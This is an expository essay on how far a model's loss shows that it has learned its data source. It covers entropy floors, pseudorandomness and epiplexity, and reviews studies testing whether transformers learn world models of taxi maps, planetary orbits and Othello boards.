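If the KL divergence between the source and the model is 0.02 bits for a whole document, their total variation distance is at most 0.1. If a document is equally likely to come from either one, a judge who sees it can guess its origin correctly at most 55% of the time. The source was therefore not hard for this learner to learn at this document length and level of accuracy.

A small excess per token adds up over a long text. An excess of 0.001 bits per token comes to 1 bit over 1,000 tokens, which gives a weak bound of 0.71. Over a million tokens the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The model's next-token probabilities are still accurate, because the same inequality puts them within an average distance of 0.022 of the true ones.

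The KL divergence between a source and a model can be large even when the distance between them is small. Suppose a model matches the source except that it gives probability 2^−1000 to one document that the source produces 1% of the time. The distance is about 0.01, but the KL divergence is about 10 bits. A model can therefore have a high excess loss because it gives far too little probability to a few events.

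Even if the source's entropy is unknown, the KL divergence cannot exceed the loss, because entropy is never negative. A model that predicts whole files with a loss of 0.02 bits per file is therefore close to its source. Every model's loss is also an upper limit on the entropy. Goldberg and colleagues describe a practical equivalent, arithmetic coding, which uses a model's next-token probabilities to compress a document to within a constant number of bits of its loss. But if the loss is 1 bit per byte, these limits only place the KL divergence between 0 and 1 bit per byte.

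### Why nobody can measure the floor in general

If secure pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient method can accurately estimate the entropy of every source from samples. A million-bit file generated from a 256-bit seed has at most 256 bits of entropy, while a million fair coin tosses have 1,000,000. Anyone with an efficient method accurate to within 400,000 bits could tell which of the two produced the samples, and so break the generator.

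Having the source's program does not always help in determining its entropy. In 1999, Oded Goldreich and Salil Vadhan showed that deciding which of two sampling programs has more entropy in its output is as hard as any problem in a class that includes several problems whose hardness cryptographers rely on.

Estimates of the floor for text come from predictors that are themselves efficient. In 1951, Claude Shannon used a person's guesses of the next letter to estimate that printed English has between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The lower figure is valid only if no predictor could guess better than the person did. Researchers now fit curves to the losses of many networks, usually of the form

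loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They call the constant E the irreducible loss. In the fit that Finzi and colleagues use for language, E is 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits. This is a forecast of what much larger networks of the same kind would achieve. For a secure generator's output, the same method would give an irreducible loss of one bit per bit, although the floor is close to zero.

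### The best efficient model of pseudorandom data

Fortnow's theorem describes what an efficient model can learn from a pseudorandom source. Let D be the distribution of a secure generator's n-bit output, U the uniform distribution, and μ any efficiently computable distribution, such as a trained network. If μ fits the generator's output at least as well as U does, so that

KL(D ‖ μ) ≤ KL(D ‖ U)

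then KL(U ‖ μ) is negligible. Any efficient model that does as well as coin-tossing on this data is therefore almost identical to coin-tossing.

The proof looks at how many more bits μ needs for a file x than the uniform distribution, which needs n bits for every file:

f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n

1. Over the generator's files, the average of f is the loss of μ minus the loss of U. By assumption, this is at most zero.
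2. Over truly random files, the average of f is KL(U ‖ μ), which is at least zero.
3. Anyone who can run the model can calculate f. If its two averages differed noticeably, f would provide an efficient test for telling the generator's files from random ones. The generator is secure, so the averages differ by a negligible amount at most.
4. KL(U ‖ μ) therefore lies between zero and a negligible amount.

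The third step requires that f has no extremely large values, because a few such values could change an average without giving an efficient test. Neural networks normally meet this condition because their final layer gives every token a probability above zero. Fortnow proves that the statistical distance between μ and U is negligible even without this condition, by mixing a tiny share of the uniform distribution into μ, which barely changes its loss.

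The argument also shows that no efficient model can beat the uniform distribution by more than a negligible amount. It does not depend on how the model is trained, so it covers every possible setting of a network's weights.

For the generator that stretches 256 bits to 1,000,000, KL(D ‖ U) is the output length minus the seed length, or 999,744 bits. The best efficient model treats all of that structure as noise. The generator can output at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible files, so D and U are almost as far apart as two distributions can be.

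### A corpus with 1% ciphertext

Ordinary corpora contain some ciphertext among much more predictable material. For illustration, suppose 99% of the bytes are text that a model predicts at a loss of 1 bit per byte, and 1% are ciphertext at 8 bits per byte. The average loss is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.07 bits per byte

The ciphertext contributes 0.08 bits to this average. Suppose it comes from a cipher that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a fresh 256-bit key for every 125,000 bytes. A predictor with unlimited computation could work out each key, so it would need only about 0.002 bits per byte of ciphertext. The ciphertext would then add only about 0.00002 bits to the average, so the keys determine almost all of the 0.08 bits that look like noise.

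If the cipher instead encrypts messages that have 1 bit of entropy per byte, the floor for this part is 0.01 and the remaining 0.07 of its loss is hidden structure. If the 1% consists of truly random bytes, nothing is hidden. The model's loss is 1.07 in each case. Measuring the loss on the 1% alone does not distinguish the cases, because it is always 8 bits per byte. A larger network or more data would not help either. People can usually tell the cases apart only from other evidence, such as a file header that names the encryption program.

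The average also doesn't show where the excess occurs. An excess of 0.08 bits could mean that the model's forecasts are slightly wrong everywhere, or that they are perfect on the text and useless on the ciphertext. Goldberg and colleagues similarly point out that a good overall compression rate does not guarantee accurate forecasts of each next symbol.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose two quantities to describe data as they appear to an observer with limited computing time. They consider every program P that can, within T steps, both generate samples and calculate the probability of any given sample. For a dataset X, let P* be the program that minimizes

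|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected loss on the whole dataset. The *time-bounded entropy* of X is the expected loss of P*. The *epiplexity* of X, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of P*.

The best program for a million coin tosses is very short and gives heads and tails equal odds on every toss, so the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and the epiplexity is tiny. A long alternating string that starts with a random bit has little of either. Data have high epiplexity when a long program predicts them better than a short one does, by enough to outweigh its extra length.

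Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has almost no epiplexity for polynomial-time observers. The coin-tossing program is always available, so epiplexity and time-bounded entropy add up to at most n bits plus a constant. The time-bounded entropy is already nearly n bits, so the epiplexity is at most a constant plus a correction for the generator's small imperfections. The 999,744 bits of structure in the earlier example therefore count entirely as randomness.

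### Estimates for text, chess and images

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training networks. Their simpler method takes the loss on new data at each training step and subtracts the loss that the finished network would have on the same data. The sum of these differences, which is the area between the loss curve and its final level, is the estimated epiplexity. This area is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls almost at once. It is large when the loss falls slowly over many steps.

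The other method trains a second network, the student, on samples that the first network generates. It adds up the KL divergence between the two networks at each step, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the samples. This produces an actual code for the student, though it takes two to ten times as long. The loss-curve method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

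Finzi and colleagues used the slower method to compare web text, chess game records and small greyscale images, with networks of up to 160 million parameters. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. It was highest for the text and lowest for the images, even though the images contained the most information. More than 99% of the information in the images, such as exact pixel values, counted as random.

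For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues applied the loss-curve method to published scaling curves. With unlimited computing power, their formula for the epiplexity of a dataset of M tokens is

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · M^(1−β)

For a trillion tokens of text, with β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion, the epiplexity is about 9 × 10^10 bits, or 11 gigabytes. The time-bounded entropy of the same text is more than 300 gigabytes. For a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images, the epiplexity is about 0.6 gigabytes.

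These figures depend heavily on the networks and the format of the data. Converting images into a more compact set of tokens raised their estimated epiplexity considerably. The estimated randomness can also include data that another efficient method could predict. For example, it included 48 steps of the cellular automaton rule 30, although a short program can compute them. The images in the smaller comparison came from CIFAR-5M, which another neural network generated. If the program that sampled them used a short seed, their true entropy could be far below the estimate.

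More computing power can also lower the estimated structure, or epiplexity. In another experiment, networks predicted 64 steps of rule 54, an automaton in which small patterns move and collide. Networks that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn more about these patterns as computing power increased. Above a certain level of computing power, networks that wrote out every fourth row did better overall, and the estimate fell sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple underlying rule. A high estimate therefore does not imply that the source follows a complicated rule.

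A model with a lower loss has not necessarily learned more. The chess models trained on data that gave the final position first had the higher loss, but their data also had the higher estimated epiplexity. After further training, these models were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead and about as good at solving chess puzzles.

### A good model that no learner can find

Fortnow's theorem shows that a good efficient model of a secure generator's output does not exist. A different example from Fortnow's paper has a perfect efficient model, but no efficient learner can find it. Take a cipher such as AES with one fixed key k, and let the source pick a random block x and print

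f_k(x), x

where f_k(x) is the encrypted block. The encrypted block is uniformly random, and x follows from it for anyone who has the key. A model with the key in its weights can give every encrypted block the same probability, then decrypt it to predict x with certainty. Its KL divergence is zero. But a learner that found such a model from examples could decrypt new blocks, and so would have broken the cipher.

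With AES's 128-bit blocks, each pair has 256 bits, of which 128 are truly random. The loss of a learner without the key is therefore about twice the floor. The following table compares this source with coin tosses and a secure generator, in bits of loss per bit of data:

| Source | Entropy floor | Best efficient model | Model an efficient learner can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
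| Generator with a fresh 256-bit seed per million bits | 0.0003 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Encrypted and original blocks, one fixed AES key | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 1 |

A training run reveals only the last column, which is about the same for all three.

Epiplexity does not fully separate these cases, because its definition uses the best program whether or not anyone could find it. Given enough pairs of original and encrypted blocks, the best program for the AES source contains the key, since 128 extra bits of program save 128 bits on every pair. The key then counts as structure, but training a network would recover none of it. Finzi and colleagues use keyed functions similarly to prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. The structure in their proof is the key of a pseudorandom function, and no bounded learner can find that key.

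Goldberg and colleagues report a 2026 result by Hirahara and Nanashima that gives a condition for predicting a particular source efficiently. The result holds whether or not one-way functions exist. Hirahara and Nanashima divide the data into blocks of length proportional to log n. For each block, they take the shortest description from which a fast program can recover it, given all the earlier blocks. Efficient prediction to a fixed accuracy is possible exactly when the average total length of these descriptions is close to the source's entropy, apart from a small overhead for each block.

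The AES source fails this test if the cipher is secure. One copy of the key would be enough to describe the original blocks in the whole dataset, but a 20-bit piece is shorter than the key, so printing the piece takes less space than including the key in its description. The earlier data determine the key, but no known fast program can extract it from them. The descriptions therefore total about twice the entropy. The condition explains what makes a source predictable, but it is no easier to check on a real corpus than the entropy floor, because it also involves the source's entropy.

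### Passing every efficient test

For many purposes, a model does not have to be close to its source in KL divergence. The uniform distribution is 999,744 bits away from the generator's output, yet no efficient test can tell them apart. This suggests the weaker goal of making the model's output indistinguishable from real data to every test in some family.

In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined a version of this called *outcome indistinguishability*, for forecasts such as the chance that a particular patient will recover. A test receives the patient's details along with either the real outcome or one drawn at random using the forecast probability. The forecasts meet the definition if no test in the chosen family can distinguish the two cases with more than a small advantage. In stricter versions, the test also has access to the forecast, to forecasts for other patients, or to the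 forecasting program's code.

The version in which tests see the forecast is closely related to *multicalibration*. Multicalibration requires that about 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of recovery do recover, both overall and within each of many overlapping groups.

Forecasts can pass all these tests without being close to the true probabilities. Suppose a pseudorandom function with a fixed key decides whether each patient recovers. The true probability is then always 0 or 1, but no efficient test can detect the error in a forecast of 50% for every patient.

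The loss of the best efficient model can be interpreted using a 2012 theorem by Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng, which Goldberg and colleagues describe. For a symbol from a small alphabet, the theorem relates the smallest KL divergence that an efficient sampler can reach to the symbol's *pseudoentropy*, the entropy it appears to have under efficient tests. If every efficient sampler has a KL divergence of at least 0.3 bits, the symbol appears to have at least 0.3 bits more entropy than it really has, and the converse also holds. Recent work has generalized the theorem using multicalibration.

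For language models, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines tests for comparing a model's k-token continuations with real ones. Each test is given the beginning of a real document and either its real continuation or one from the model. A test might return 1 if the continuation breaks some rule, such as leaving a bracket open, and 0 otherwise. A test's advantage is the average difference between its values on the model's continuations and on real ones.

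A low enough loss rules out a large advantage, because any successful test can be used to improve the model. Suppose a test flags 6% of the model's continuations but only 1% of real ones, an advantage a of 0.05. We can make the model's flagged continuations somewhat less likely and scale up the others to compensate. With the right adjustment, which multiplies the flagged probabilities by e^(−4a), the loss over the k tokens falls by at least

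2a² nats

which is 0.005 nats here, or about 0.007 bits. If no slightly larger model has a noticeably lower loss, then no small test has a noticeable advantage. This conclusion does not require knowing the entropy floor, so it is one of the few guarantees that researchers could hope to support with measured losses. They would still need to know that no slightly larger model does better, and a failed attempt to train one does not prove that.

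A model that passes such tests need not resemble its source in the ordinary statistical sense. Sitan Chen and colleagues showed this in 2022 for *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network, the generator, learns to produce data that another, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real examples. Assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist, they constructed small generator networks for many natural target distributions. Each network's output is far from its target, but the difference cannot be detected by any polynomial-size discriminator whose output does not change too sharply with its input. They measured distance by how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Here the model is pseudorandom and the target is not, the reverse of the situation in Fortnow's theorem.

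If people use a model's output only in efficient computations, undetectable differences from the source do not matter, because a noticeably different result would be a successful test. These differences start to matter when someone obtains information that was not available to the tests. For example, if a company publishes an old encryption key, anyone can use it to decrypt the company's old messages in a language model's training data, but the model cannot, because it learned to treat them as noise. Its loss before the key was published would have been the same if those messages had been random bytes.

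## Trained models that predict well without the true mechanism

A model can predict very well without learning the process that generated the data, even when nothing in the data is encrypted. This can happen for at least three reasons.

Several mechanisms may produce the same data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which accurately predicted what observers on Earth would see but implied that the Moon's distance varied by a factor of two. Better predictions of directions in the sky would not have exposed this mistake, because directions alone contain almost no information about distance.

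A model may also be accurate only where data are dense. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is unusual, and the model's loss in those situations is one bit higher than necessary. That adds only 0.001 bits to the average loss, but anyone who regularly uses the model in such situations will find it unreliable.

Finally, a network can do only a limited amount of computation before each prediction. If the true mechanism needs more steps than that, the network has to use shortcuts.

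### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. Each sequence listed the origin and destination, followed by the compass direction of every move. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One dataset contained shortest routes and another random walks.

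The models' top choice for the next move was legal nearly 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

However, a model can pass the legality test with no information about the state of the world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that ignores the board and chooses columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

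They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The *compression* test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two such routes. The *distinction* test checks whether the continuations it accepts differ correctly after routes that lead to different places. A perfect score on either test is 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on compression, and 0.35 and 0.20 on two measures of distinction.

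Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

The weakness caused failures when the models had to take detours. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's choices with random legal moves cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three-quarters of its choices were replaced.

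### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activations and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, a simple readout of these activations identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. Another readout found the correct next intersection for 89% of legal moves.

A readout can detect information that the model never uses, so Beckmann and colleagues also changed the activations. They replaced the code for the taxi's current intersection with the code for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from that intersection. Inserting codes for random intersections produced that move only 8% of the time.

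They trace the failures to crowding. The codes for thousands of intersections share a small part of the model's internal space, so a signal for another position can override a weak signal for the true one. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test used to reconstruct the map. Artificially strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

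The compression test also partly measures how hard the continuation is. Beckmann and colleagues kept the two initial routes fixed and moved the destination farther away. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the model's activations still encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes.

The evidence now suggests that the random-walk model has a good map but tracks its position unreliably in rare situations. The original criticism holds up better for the shortest-route model, where the same readout reached 90% accuracy for only 13% of intersections. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the training data had no examples of what to do after one.

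Changing the training also helps. Teoh and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move. They prove that if a model does both this and next-token prediction perfectly, its internal state summarizes everything in the past that is useful for predicting the future. On the random walks, the extra task raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of routes that were valid under frequent detours from 85% to 95%. Training a model to predict several moves ahead also produced 95% valid routes under frequent detours, but compression was only 0.64.

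Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Their ordinary transformer also scored higher than the 2024 one, so part of that model's failure may have come from stopping training too early.

### Planets without Newton's law

The law behind planetary orbits fits on one line, far less than the thousands of separate facts in a map of Manhattan. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

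They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to summarize the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, three of which did not include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

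The five formulas may not correspond to five rules inside the network, because symbolic regression returns a formula even for noisy predictions that follow no rule. The comparison model also had an important advantage because it had the masses. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a perfect physicist who saw only the positions in a new solar system could calculate a planet's acceleration but not the force on it. But the missing masses do not explain why the formulas did not include distance.

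Vafa and colleagues used a more general test that does not rely on any one formula. They trained copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities, then looked at how each copy extended the pattern to new inputs. This measures the model's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The copies often made similar predictions for very different physical states and different predictions for similar ones.

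### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this failure to the data format. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Even after training, its codes reflected the true layout only roughly.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary decimal coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not grow during long predictions. They then varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, simple readouts recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is perfect) and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

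A program can predict an orbit by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it, as Kepler would have done, or by calculating the force at each step, as Newton would have. On clean data both methods give the same positions, and so the same loss. Here, networks that saw a long history learned to fit the ellipse, while those that saw a short one learned to calculate the force. The networks with a long history also made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have meant choosing one that did not use Newton's law.

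The readouts are weaker evidence for Newton than they seem. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(x_(t+1) − 2x_t + x_(t−1)) / Δt²

for each coordinate x. This is a weighted sum of three consecutive positions, so a network that sees two positions and accurately predicts the third could pass a linear test for the components of force without calculating them on the way. The experiment also used simpler data than the original, with a fixed gravitational strength and a single time step. It shows that ordinary transformers can come much closer to Newton's law than the 2025 result suggested, but not that they would find it unprompted.

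### Board states in game-playing transformers

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a model of the underlying world comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. When the training games consisted of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time. Readouts of its activations identified the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When Li and colleagues changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit that board. Adam Karvonen later reported similar results for chess.

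These experiments are strong evidence that next-token prediction can capture more than superficial patterns. A list of Othello moves does not record which discs have changed colour, but the network represented this information and used it.

In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to two of Li's Othello networks, and the results depended on the training games. The network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, and continued to play legally after detours. The network trained on championship games failed all three tests. Strong players avoid most of the possible positions, so championship games leave them out, just as shortest routes leave out wrong turns.

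A representation that is good enough to predict moves may still be a poor basis for other tasks. In the planet study, Vafa and colleagues took several types of network trained on Othello and trained them further on arbitrary labels attached to boards. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label. The transformer scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect, about the same as a transformer with no previous Othello training. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often made errors that did not change the set of legal moves.

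This makes sense given the original task, since two boards with the same legal moves need the same answer about what is legal next. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model also tended to have similar codes for intersections with the same legal moves. They argue that this makes the model more robust, because confusing two such intersections does no immediate harm. The similarity does not prevent the model from also telling the intersections apart.

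### Models that hold more than the generator

The models described so far had less structure than the process that generated the data, but a good predictor sometimes needs more. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about murder mysteries. A reader who predicts the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues, but the author can choose the murderer first and write the clues to match.

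Their experiment with rule 30 and h missing starting cells has the same form. The compute needed for training grew exponentially with h, as if the networks were trying every combination of values for the missing cells. The program that produced the data only applies the rule and then deletes h of the starting cells, so it contains no such search.

However, a more efficient method exists. After four steps, each final cell depends on only nine adjacent starting cells. A program that moves around the ring therefore needs to track only the possible values of the eight cells it passed most recently and the eight where it started. There are at most 2^16 = 65,536 combinations of these values, no matter how many cells are missing. For a long gap, this is far fewer than 2^h, so the exponential growth reflects what the network learned and is not a lower bound for every learner.

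In a second experiment by Finzi and colleagues, the missing information was easy to infer. The data contained a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, and then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from that table. When part of the table was missing, the network first learned to use the part it had. It later learned to estimate the rest from how often one symbol had followed another earlier in the sequence, which the best predictor must do even though the generator never does.

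Classical information theory does not capture this difference because it sets no limit on computing time. With unlimited time, a short program can reverse any computation by trying every possible input, so the shortest program for running a computation backwards is never much longer than the shortest one for running it forwards. A time-limited predictor cannot try every input and may need many special methods instead. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how much longer than the generator such a predictor may have to be, but they do not prove this.

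Shortcuts for forward computation can be longer than the rule too. In the cellular automaton rule 54, a cell's new value is

own value XOR (left neighbour OR right neighbour)

This rule creates small moving patterns called gliders. A network that has to predict a distant row directly cannot apply the rule enough times, but it can learn how gliders behave. With little computing power, such networks did better than networks that wrote out the intermediate rows. With more computing power, the networks that wrote out the rows did better. Finzi and colleagues think this is because writing out rows then let a network apply the short rule repeatedly.

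They expect such a reversal to be rare in natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure. The gliders are still real features of the data, much as storms are real features of the atmosphere even though the laws of physics have no term for them. A model built from such features can be larger than the source's program and still not contain that program.

### Tests that change something

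Lower loss on data from the same source cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that produce identical data, so a test has to change something. The taxi detours changed the inputs, the additional training on forces and boards changed the task, and the edits to activations changed the model's internal state.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent chooses well after a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its choices determine a causal model of that environment. This explains why changes can be so informative. The theorem is about an agent that makes decisions, not a predictor trained on a fixed corpus.

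Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and earns a point if its decision matches the weather. Left alone, the weather brings rain with probability 0.2. Now suppose that someone can force rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of rain becomes

q + 0.2 · (1 − q)

which reaches one half when q = 0.375. An optimal agent starts carrying an umbrella at exactly that point. An observer who finds the switching point can work backwards to the original 0.2.

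The same method reveals causes. Lowering the air pressure makes rain more likely and moves an optimal agent's switching point, while turning the barometer's needle by hand does neither. An ordinary predictor trained on records without such interventions could do perfectly well by treating the needle as if it caused the rain.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must choose optimally after every change in a large family, including random mixtures of changes to individual variables. It may adapt its decisions to each change. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward, and the best decision must depend on how those variables behave. The result covers only causes that affect the reward, and it allows rare exceptions where probabilities happen to cancel. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate.

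The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a model that has merely reached a low loss on text. It also does not imply that the causal model is stored in a form that is easy to read. Richens and co-authors proved a related result in 2025 for agents that reliably achieve a wide range of goals requiring several steps. That result does not cover agents whose goals involve only the next step.

The practical tests check only a few changes, and each has a weakness. Detours may cause even a model with a good map to lose track of its location. Additional training can alter the model, and the outcome depends on the method. Editing activations gives the most direct evidence of what a model uses, but researchers have to know what to look for. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) lets people and AI systems explore small grid worlds, then tests them on altered versions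 that require planning or noticing a change. People outperformed all five leading AI models on every type of task, though the results concern what the models learned while exploring rather than in training.

### Which failures are cryptographic?

Cryptographic hardness can explain a failure to learn only if every efficient learner would also fail. One efficient method that succeeds on the same data rules out this explanation, while success after a change in the data or training is weaker evidence of another cause.

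| What the model missed | Likely cause | Evidence against a cryptographic cause |
|---|---|---|
| Position on long taxi routes | Too few examples of such situations | The model has an accurate map, and a stronger position signal helps |
| Most of the street map, after training on shortest routes | No examples of wrong turns | Random walks on the same streets teach the map |
| Newton's law | Several mechanisms fit the orbits, and the format and long history favour others | Other networks have recovered it |
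| The full Othello board, on new tasks | Predicting legal moves does not require the whole board | A simple program can calculate the board from the moves |
| An efficient way to fill gaps under rule 30 | Training found an expensive search | A program can track a few cells at a time |
| The short rule behind rule 54 | Too little computation per prediction | Writing out intermediate rows helps |

We don't need cryptographic hardness to explain any of these failures. In the first four cases, the models predicted their training data well, whereas the hardness theorems are about data sources that efficient learners predict badly.

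Cryptography can hide a mechanism even from a model with a perfect loss, as in the source that cubes a random number modulo the product of two large primes. Newton's law of gravitation is not hidden this way. It is short and fast to compute, and the accelerations it predicts can be calculated from a few successive positions. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered it from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. The transformer therefore failed to find the law because of its inductive bias and because the orbits leave some of the mechanism undetermined.

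A cryptographic obstacle would require different fixes. Suppose an agent's reward depends on predicting a pseudorandom function with a fixed key. More varied examples, a longer history or a different network would not help any computationally bounded learner, but revealing the function's intermediate values might. So if any of the first three changes fixes a failure, the cause was not cryptographic, though a failure that survives all three may still come from a weakness shared by the methods tried.
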